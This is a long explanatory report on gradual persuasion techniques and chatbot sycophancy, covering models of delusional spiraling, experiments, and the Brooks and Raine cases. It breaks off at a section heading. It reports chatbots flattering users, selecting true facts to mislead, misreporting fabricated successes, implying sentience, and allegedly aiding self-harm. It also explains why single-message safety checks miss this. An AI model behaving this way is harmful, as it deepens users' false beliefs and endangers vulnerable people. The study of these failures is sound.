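In the low-ball technique, the request stays the same but becomes more demanding after the person agrees to it. For example, a car salesman agrees on a price with a customer, then says the car will cost $500 more. Cialdini and others tested the technique in 1978 by asking students to take part in an experiment that started at 7 a.m. Some students were told the time before they decided, and others only after they had agreed. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) lists the results. Of the 34 students who were told afterward, 18 complied, compared with 7 of the 29 who were told beforehand. In Cialdini's second experiment, 6 of 10 people complied with the low-ball request, compared with 2 of 10 in the other group. In the third, the figures were 29 of 48 and 15 of 48.

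Pooling 19 published studies with 1,749 participants, Burger and Caputo found that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, in which they agreed before hearing the full terms, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at once. Results varied widely between studies. In one, 75% complied after a low-ball and 4% without it, while in another the figures were 5% and 20%. Because the analysis covers only published studies, it may overstate the effect if researchers did not publish disappointing results.

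Commitment has better support as an explanation for the low-ball than for foot-in-the-door. The low-ball works only when people feel free to refuse the initial request. Its effect shrinks or disappears when a different person announces the higher cost, and is weaker when the requester interrupts people before they can say yes aloud. Burger and Caputo think people may feel bound to the action and to the requester, and may also worry about looking cheap or insincere. They say there isn't yet enough evidence to rank these explanations.

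The size of the step matters too. In 1989 Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked some people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society outright, and asked others to agree to a smaller sum first.

| First request | Final total | Share who gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | $2 | 40.5% |
| $1 | $2 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $2 | 10.8% |

Only the smallest increase, of one third, did better than asking outright. The figures correspond to 15 of 37 people against 10 of 38, a gap that chance could easily produce. But Burger and Caputo found the same tendency across published studies, since all four in which the low-ball failed to raise compliance had used a second request much larger than the first. They suggest that a big jump annoys people, or that people compare the new request with the old one and reject it if the difference is too large.

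A patient fundraiser might therefore try to go from 50 cents to $2 in five increases of about a third. These studies don't show whether that would work, because the low-ball procedure raises the cost only once. It can't work indefinitely. Ten increases of a third would turn $1.50 into about $27, and a hundred would turn it into $4.7 trillion. The donor would refuse at some point, but an experiment with one increase can't show when.

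### Thirty steps of fifteen volts

Researchers have occasionally used longer sequences. In 1981 Goldman, Creason and McCall tried a "two-feet-in-the-door" procedure, making two smaller requests before the main one. The best-known long series comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping to study punishment and learning. Each time an unseen "learner" gave a wrong answer, the experimenter told the volunteer to press the next switch on a shock generator, whose thirty switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor, and there were no real shocks. In one version, according to *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017), 26 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts, two steps past the switch marked as a danger.

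In 1981 Stephen Gilbert argued that the gradual series of shocks explained part of this obedience. According to the summary of his argument in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), the first switch does little more than tell the learner that he made a mistake, and each later shock is barely stronger than the last. Someone who has just given 135 volts may find it hard to explain why 150 is unacceptable. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call the process "multiple foot-in-the-door".

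The obvious test of Gilbert's reading is to skip the early switches and ask people to start at 150 volts. Grzyb and Doliński ran experiments on that question, but still wrote afterwards that nobody had demonstrated his reading empirically. Other modern studies keep the gradual increases. Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped everyone at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to spare them the worst of the stress. He found 28 of 40 people ready to go on, against 33 of 40 in Milgram's comparable version. SPSP reports that in Poland, 90% of 80 participants pressed all ten switches. These results suggest that Milgram's volunteers were not peculiar to their time, but they don't show how much the increments contributed, because everyone faced the same ones.

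Milgram's own variations are more informative. He ran 24 conditions, and a clear majority went to the end in only some of them. Künstler (2024) found that an average of 54.61% of volunteers completed the series in conditions where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11.25% where they could stop without a confrontation. The shock generator had the same steps in every condition, so something else must explain the difference. Russell and Künstler think much of it comes from fear of defying someone to their face. The steps could still add to that pressure, since making a scene over a small increase seems less justified.

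There are several other explanations. Milgram thought people entered an "agentic state" and saw themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Reicher and Haslam argue that volunteers identified with the scientist and believed in the work. *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity* (Doliński and Grzyb, 2024) describes volunteers as torn between wanting to avoid hurting the learner and wanting to avoid letting down the experimenter. The 2025 study tested whether responsibility matters by having some volunteers teach the learner before examining him. Of those who only examined him, 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of 40 who had also taught him, but the difference was not statistically significant.

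A gradual series of requests seems to work only if other signals also change gradually. Of the 14 volunteers who refused in Milgram's comparable version, seven had done so by 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. The shock had risen by the same 15 volts as in earlier steps, but the situation had plainly changed. Similarly, the experimenter's first three prompts, phrased as requests or suggestions, generally kept people going, while the fourth, which told them they had no choice, always failed.

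### Longer chains, and requests made by software

A few experiments have tested the technique by computer. Guéguen (2002) emailed students to ask for a little help with a computer file before asking them to fill in a long survey, and more of them agreed to the survey than when he asked for it directly. In *AI-based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance* (2021), Adam, Wessel and Benlian had a chatbot make a small request before asking users for feedback on the service. The small request increased agreement, as did making the chatbot speak more like a human. These results suggest that the technique can work without face-to-face contact. But each experiment used only two requests, and the larger one was for a survey response or feedback, which few people would regret giving.

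Extrapolating from such short series is risky because people can leave at every step. In Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 people obeyed through all thirty switches, so an average of about 1.4% of those still obeying refused at each switch. If that rate continued, only about one person in seven million would still be obeying after 1,100 steps, the number of replies Ruth received in her year. The rate did fall, from roughly 1.9% per switch up to 150 volts to 1.2% after that. Obeying may have made it easier to obey again, or the most reluctant people may have already left, and those who remained would have been just as obedient without the earlier switches.

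To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to randomly assign each person a number of earlier requests, perhaps none, ten or a hundred. Everyone would then get the same final request, and people who quit early would count as refusing it. Freedman and Fraser's design already does this for one earlier request. With a hundred, the experiment would need to run for weeks, and testing a case like Ruth's would take a year.

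Ruth's case also differs in kind, because her assistant never asks her for anything. She therefore has no natural moment to refuse and no sudden increase in demands to make her suspicious. She has also made no promise to the assistant that could bind her the way a low-ball does. Self-perception could still affect her, because she writes half of the conversation. When she complains that her sister never listens, she does so freely and for no reward, and people tend to draw conclusions about themselves from what they do under those conditions.

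## A chatbot that tells only truths and still misleads

When Ruth complains that her sister never listens, she reveals her opinion, and the assistant can fit its reply to it. Chatbots often do this by agreeing, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, in which developers adjust chatbots towards answers that people rate highly. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) cites research showing that such ratings reward answers that match people's existing beliefs.

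Some users have become convinced of wild ideas during long conversations with chatbots. It is tempting to blame their reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether the same thing could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their model has a user, a chatbot (the "bot") and a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out undecided, and the true answer is "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps:

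1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, like two headlines from the day's news.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks it at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced.
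4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, $r$ here and $\pi$ in the paper, is the chance that the bot responds sycophantically in any given round. Otherwise it responds impartially. The bot doesn't promote a fixed view, so if the user voices the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic response will support that one.

The user is an ideal Bayesian, so she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, without mistakes or wishful thinking. She multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To do this, she needs a view about how the bot chooses its facts. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the answer together as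 the conversation goes on. The bot can also be one of two kinds. A fabricating bot may invent a fact, while a factual bot must report one of the two true facts it drew.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Each fact had a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood. They call a conversation a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They chose these numbers arbitrarily, but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them.

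| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating bot | Spirals rise with the sycophancy rate, from nearly none to half of all conversations | Far fewer spirals; more than with an impartial bot at rates of 0.1 to 0.5, then a decline from 0.6 |
| Factual bot | Fewer spirals than with fabrication, but more than with an impartial bot even at a rate of 0.1 | Fewer than for a naive user, but rising with the rate and above the impartial level from 0.2 |

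Even an impartial bot caused a few spirals, because a run of misleading facts can occur by chance. Another bot, included to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of falsehood, invented facts at random, whatever the user had said. It also misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero.

An informed user was more vulnerable to the factual bot than to the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when a bot selects truths than when it makes things up.

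### Why true facts can mislead

The paper relies on simulation, but its settings are simple enough that the case of a factual bot and a naive user can be worked out by hand. The arithmetic below is not from the paper.

A fact that points to the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not (3/5 against 2/5), so it multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A fact that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. One of each cancels out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An undecided user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1, once the facts pointing to it outnumber the others by twelve. A difference of eleven gives odds of about 86 to 1, and twelve gives about 130 to 1.

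Of the two facts the bot draws, both point to the truth with probability 0.36, both point to the falsehood with probability 0.16, and they disagree with probability 0.48. The bot has a real choice only when they disagree. Suppose it is always sycophantic. If the user voices the falsehood, the bot can support it whenever at least one fact does, which is 64% of the time. If she voices the truth, it reports a fact for the falsehood only when it has nothing else, which is 16% of the time. If $q$ is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next fact favours the falsehood is

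$$0.64q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48q$$

This is more than one half when $q$ is above about 0.71. An undecided user who sees three more facts for the falsehood than against it becomes 77% confident in it. The next fact is then more likely to move her further from the truth than back towards it.

For a bot with sycophancy rate $r$, the chance is $0.4 + 0.48r(q - 0.5)$, and it equals one half at

$$q = 0.5 + \frac{0.208}{r}$$

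Confidence can't exceed 1, so this tipping point exists only if $r$ is at least about 0.42. The last column of the table gives the chance that the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood if the conversation has no limit on its length. A limit of 100 rounds would lower these figures somewhat.

| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point | Chance of ever reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% |
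| 0.1 | none | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 15% |

Below a rate of 0.42, the facts move the user back toward the truth on average, however confident she has become. She may spiral after a run of bad luck, but she will recover if she keeps talking. Above 0.42, some users who pass the tipping point never recover. This is the amplifying case from the start of the report, except that the bot also amplifies true beliefs, and does so more often.

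So it matters whether real chatbots are above or below 0.42. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50% to 70% from tests of leading models by Fanous and others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that in the same tests, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. These figures fall on opposite sides of 0.42, and neither is quite the rate in Chandra and colleagues' model, which is how often a bot picks its facts to please the user. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, used another measure and found sycophancy in 38–42% of conversations with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57–64% with GLM 5.3 and 67–72% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

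Requiring the bot to be factual also protects users less when it has more facts to choose from. If the bot drew ten facts each round instead of two, at least one would favour the falsehood 99.4% of the time. A factual bot could then support almost any opinion the user voiced, and if it were always sycophantic, its tipping point would fall to just over 50%. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts to choose from on most subjects.

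### What a check on each message would miss

Every message from the factual bot is true and could have come from an impartial bot, so no test of a single message can tell the two apart. Comparing the bots' first replies to many undecided users doesn't help either, because 40% of those replies will favour the falsehood whether the bot is impartial or always sycophantic. Yet most sycophancy benchmarks use a single turn, as *CoMPASS* (2026) points out.

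The bots differ in the correlation between the user's opinion and the bot's choice of fact. Like the lean in Ruth's assistant, this difference shows only across many replies. Even if every reply in a log is true, the log may be an unfair sample of the facts.

An auditor who could see both facts in each round would learn about the bot's sycophancy only when the facts disagreed, which happens 48% of the time. Collecting ten such cases would take about 21 rounds. An always-sycophantic bot would side with the user in all ten, while an impartial bot would have about a one in a thousand chance of doing so. Milder sycophancy is much harder to detect. At a rate of 0.5, the bot sides with the user in 75% of the rounds where the facts disagree, and the auditor would need about 50 rounds in total at the usual statistical standards. At a rate of 0.1, it does so in 55% of them, and the auditor would need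 about 1,300. Few users talk to a chatbot about one question for that long, so the auditor would have to pool many people's conversations.

### What the informed user can and can't do

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a result in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, twice the share who are guilty, despite knowing how the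 investigation works.

A bot that selects facts resembles the prosecutor, although it has no verdict in mind. But the informed user is better protected than the comparison suggests. If her picture of the bot is right, its sycophancy rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. By a standard result in probability, the evidence then has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever making the falsehood look 99 times as likely as the truth. So, averaged over all sycophancy rates, at most about 1% of her conversations can end in a catastrophic spiral. The share may be higher at some rates, which is consistent with the simulations.

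The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore applies most strongly to the naive user, who reasons flawlessly from a false assumption about her source. Real users may be closer to her than to the informed user, or may know about sycophancy and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed it grew sceptical and others welcomed it. A small risk also matters when there are many users, and Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

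Even a rational user can't fully see through the selection in Chandra's model, because the bot always reports exactly one fact and so its silence about the other is not suspicious. This differs from the markets studied by the economists Grossman and Milgrom, who argued that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so sellers end up disclosing everything. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies their argument to AI. If Chandra's bot had to report both facts, it would have nothing to select and the problem would go away, but such a rule is much less practical with ten thousand facts than with two.

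### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The user in the model voices each opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so when she is 70% confident in one answer, she still argues for the other 30% of the time. Real people may be more consistent. If she always voiced the answer she thought more likely, the chance of a spiral with a factual bot that is always sycophantic would rise from 15% to about 27%. If she asked neutral questions without revealing her opinion, the bot would have no opinion to match.

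She also learns nothing from anyone else, which is a big assumption. Suppose she comes across unselected facts outside the conversation and trusts them as much as the bot's. When she is almost certain of the falsehood, seven outside facts for every five rounds would cancel the pull of an always-sycophantic bot. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, one outside fact for every five rounds would be enough. Someone who reads a newspaper and argues with friends should be fairly hard to trap in a false belief.

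But sycophancy may also weaken those outside ties. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair conflicts, more trusting of the AI and more dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that found the effect its title describes. If these effects hold in everyday life, the assumption that a user has no outside sources becomes more accurate the longer they talk to the bot.

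Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build outside evidence into a different model. They measure belief by the logarithm of the odds, $x$, which is 0 for an undecided user and positive for one who leans towards the delusion. When the user has no prior lean either way, it changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - 2c\sinh x$$

The last term is the user's tendency to return to doubt. The feedback strength $a$ is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. If $a$ is below $2c$, the user always drifts back to being undecided, and if it is above, the user settles on one side or the other. This tendency gets much stronger as confidence grows, so holding a user at 99% takes feedback about eleven times the threshold. Chandra's naive user has no such tendency and can become as certain as the facts allow.

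In Ghosh and colleagues' model, strong and authentic evidence can correct a user's delusion. But evidence that the assistant picks to match the user's belief adds to the feedback reinforcing it. They recommend checking where the evidence comes from, and starting several new conversations, some leaning slightly toward the belief and some slightly against it, to see whether the assistant's evidence changes sides.

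Chandra's model also has a single sycophancy rate, while real sycophancy has several forms. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations with deluded or distressed users, distinguishes accepting the user's premises, hedging, and giving emotional validation. Longer streaks of validation were associated with worse safety scores at risky moments (a correlation of about −0.33), while streaks of hedging were associated with better ones. The model also assumes that the user never leaves. Spiraling takes at least twelve rounds in the model, so anyone who loses interest after ten would leave before it could happen, and those who stay may be the people who most enjoy being agreed with.

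### Experiments on selected truths

Batista and Griffiths allow more than two answers. In their analysis, the AI gives each user examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. They prove that the average of users' beliefs stays the same, while each user becomes more and more certain of some hypothesis, whether or not it is true. A survey that compared average opinion before and after would show no change.

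An experiment tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Its instructions differed between groups.

| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
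|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In the first group, the instructions also required every sequence to obey the true rule, so the AI could mislead people without giving a false example. Default GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version told to confirm people's guesses. The difference between the first and third groups in how often people discovered the rule could be due to chance, but the gap between default behaviour and random numbers is large. The typical participant finished in about five minutes and had nothing at stake, so it's unclear whether people would give up a political or personal belief as easily as a guess about numbers.

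*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs that people care about more. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue that it was true. Their belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. Part of the difference came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was still 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

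Even with the truth rule, an automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's relevant claims as false. But most of the remaining effect seems to come from paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Unlike in Chandra's model, GPT-4o had a fixed conclusion to argue for and each person had only one conversation. Still, the experiment suggests that banning false statements weakens this kind of influence without removing it. In the experiments without the truth rule, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims brought people's belief below where it had started. There is little to correct in this way when the individual claims are true.

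### Loops between people and machines

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether a small bias grows as it passes between people and an AI system. First, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad.

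The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a system can't predict an answer from the picture, it does best by guessing the more common one. The researchers checked this by training the classifier on random answers, 53% of them "sad". It then called every group sad.

Fifty new people judged groups of faces, and after each judgment they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before using the classifier, 50.7% in the first 50 rounds with it, and 61.4% in the last 50 of 300 rounds. These were the answers people gave before they saw the classifier's answer for that group, so they had picked up its habit rather than copied its answers. A test that stopped after 50 exchanges would have found almost no effect.

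The bias didn't grow when the partner's answers came from other people. To find out why, the researchers swapped the labels. People who saw the classifier's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who saw human answers labeled as AI reached 54.6%. So the classifier's consistent bias and people's readiness to learn from an AI both contributed.

In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were too high by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before, and by 5.0 in a longer version of the experiment. They underestimated the algorithm's influence, thinking that an accurate algorithm had affected them more when the two had affected them equally. The accurate algorithm improved their judgements, so the same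 kind of learning can help people as well as mislead them.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were White men. Participants guessed who was a financial manager before and after seeing these pictures for a second and a half at a time. The share of guesses that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. It didn't rise for a group who saw abstract patterns instead.

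In these experiments, bias passed only once from people to the machine and on to other people. Nobody retrained the classifier on the answers of the people it had biased, and its answers didn't depend on who was using it. So the results show influence building up over 300 exchanges, but they don't show what happens when a system responds to each user's growing belief. The researchers also didn't test how long the bias lasted.

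Evidence from chatbots is more mixed. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a chatbot about feminism. Even the version not told to take a side shifted opinion in favour of feminism. Sycophancy alone should push people further the way they already lean, so a shared shift suggests another cause, such as a slant in the chatbot's arguments.

*PRISM-X* (2026) comes closer to the loop in Chandra's model. In conversations between people and language models, the more sycophantic one side's turn was, the more sycophantic the other side's next turn tended to be. The link from user to model (coefficient 0.151) was more than twice as strong as the link from model to user (0.057). These are correlations, and a shared cause, such as a friendly topic, could explain part of them.

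The researchers then replaced the people with language models playing users. The loop no longer appeared, and after a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. This is a problem for anyone who tests long conversations with simulated users. *FIGS* got nearly the same sycophancy rates with three different simulated users, but their agreement doesn't show that any of them behaves like a person.

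## Long chatbot conversations that reinforced delusions

Simulated users are a poor guide to how people behave in long conversations, so researchers and journalists have studied logs of real ones. One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the internet's security. He gave his entire log to the New York Times, whose findings are reprinted in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the main events.

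### Three weeks in May

The conversation began on 6 May with a children's video about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number and remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the log for the Times, thinks the chatbot's tone changed at this point from straightforward to flattering. Within 36 messages of the first question about pi, ChatGPT was comparing Brooks's ideas to those of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

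When Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and mentioned that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education. Over the next three weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Meanwhile, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to do more serious things. On the first night it suggested writing a manifesto. By 8 May it was talking about a patent, and Brooks paid for a subscription so they could test the theory on encryption. On 15 May he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, using documents ChatGPT had prepared. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were, and on 17 May it wrote that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". Brooks started peeking through his curtains before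 he went out.

Much of what ChatGPT told Brooks was false. At first it wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when they made little progress it reported successes that had not happened. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the work for the Times and found that it blurred the technical and looser meanings of the same words, which Brooks couldn't have spotted himself.

Brooks had other people to talk to, but his closest friend found the theory exciting, and when his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT wrote a long message on why his brother was mistaken. In Chandra's model, a modest supply of outside facts is enough to prevent a spiral, but the outside evidence Brooks received came with the chatbot's interpretation attached.

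On 24 May Brooks described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. He pasted each chatbot's replies into the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT wrote that the discoveries were fiction. The Times attributes Gemini's answer to its coming to the story fresh, but that is only part of the explanation. When Brooks had tried Gemini some days earlier, it answered that if the theory worked, his mind was almost without precedent in history. Milton writes that Brooks asked more neutrally the second time and framed the question as a hypothetical.

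Brooks's log only partly fits the pattern of harmless parts adding up to a harmful whole, because some replies, such as the one about surveillance, would alarm a reviewer who had read nothing else. The early replies look more like the ones Ruth gets, since there is nothing wrong with praising a remark about pi. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, applied the company's safety tools to one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. As Milton reports, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. A good check on single replies would probably have caught the spiral within days, but only if someone had run it on the replies Brooks was getting and not just on test questions before release.

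### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

PolitiFact reports that the family alleges ChatGPT gradually became Adam's closest confidant and validated everything he said. When he wrote that his brother knew only part of him, it replied that it had seen all of him and was still his friend. The family also alleges that it gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in, and offered to help him write a note.

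OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but denies responsibility. It says that Adam showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms of use forbidding the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. It also says the family quoted selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

Both sides could be right about the individual messages. Suppose a safeguard works in 95% of the replies where it matters and failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 64% over 20 such replies and more than 99% over 100. A log with a hundred correct referrals can therefore also contain a few disastrous replies, and the few replies in the complaint don't show what the rest of the log was like.

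In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine suit with eleven others, including one by Brooks, and paused all twelve until a trial judge took charge (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported joining them, and Adam's father had opposed it. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December, there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still trying to find out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

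Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict liability, which doesn't require a plaintiff to prove carelessness, covers only products. OpenAI's filings describe it as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

### What nineteen logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or a relative's, had been psychologically harmed by a chatbot. Some volunteered through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to run. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages but the average has about 82, so a minority of very long conversations accounts for most of the messages. About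 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model named in Brooks's suit.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for labeling what each message did, such as claiming that other people admire the user. They cut the list to 28 over several rounds. Six of the 28 describe kinds of sycophancy. The others cover romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence.

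The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message along with the three before it and scored how well the message fit the code from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or higher usually counted as a match, but codes about harm required at least a 9.

To check the model's work, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten at random, for a total of 560. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure that is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.566. The human judges scored 0.613 among themselves, so the model did nearly as well as a person on a task where people often disagree. It did far worse on some codes, such as the one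 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, where its kappa was only 0.08. Any count of those messages is therefore almost worthless.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
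| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with any of the six kinds of sycophancy as over 70% in one passage and over 80% in another. Both figures include summarising what the user has said, which a good listener also does, so the 37.5% for grand significance is more informative. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed some sign of delusion, but that category is also broad and includes treating the chatbot as a person.

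Every user expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot and treated it as sentient at some point. The conversations seem to have involved feedback, since in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The researchers also read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages that the model had missed. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures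 for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

### What the length of a conversation can show

Moore and colleagues also estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after a message that matched each code. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot message that implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

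The result mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The analysis controls for a message's relative position, or how far through the conversation it comes. If a message sits halfway through and 200 messages follow it, the conversation has about 400 in total, so comparing messages at the same relative position mostly compares the total lengths of their conversations. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people may need a long conversation before they become attached. The researchers say that either is possible.

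The labelling has a similar limitation. The model saw only four messages at a time, so it could recognise a delusional message but not a gradual change in the user. A log like Ruth's, in which every reply leaned slightly one way, might receive hardly any labels.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge the study's larger limits. All 19 cases come from people able and willing to report harm, and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusion. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether 37.5% is far above the rate in ordinary conversations with the same model. The researchers had no diagnoses, and the logs often covered only part of a person's chatbot use. Most importantly, the study can't show that a chatbot caused a delusion, because a user who already believes in a cosmic mission will bring it up and the chatbot will then reply about it. The same group is working on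 a separate study of whether the user or the chatbot tends to lead.

### Why safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows

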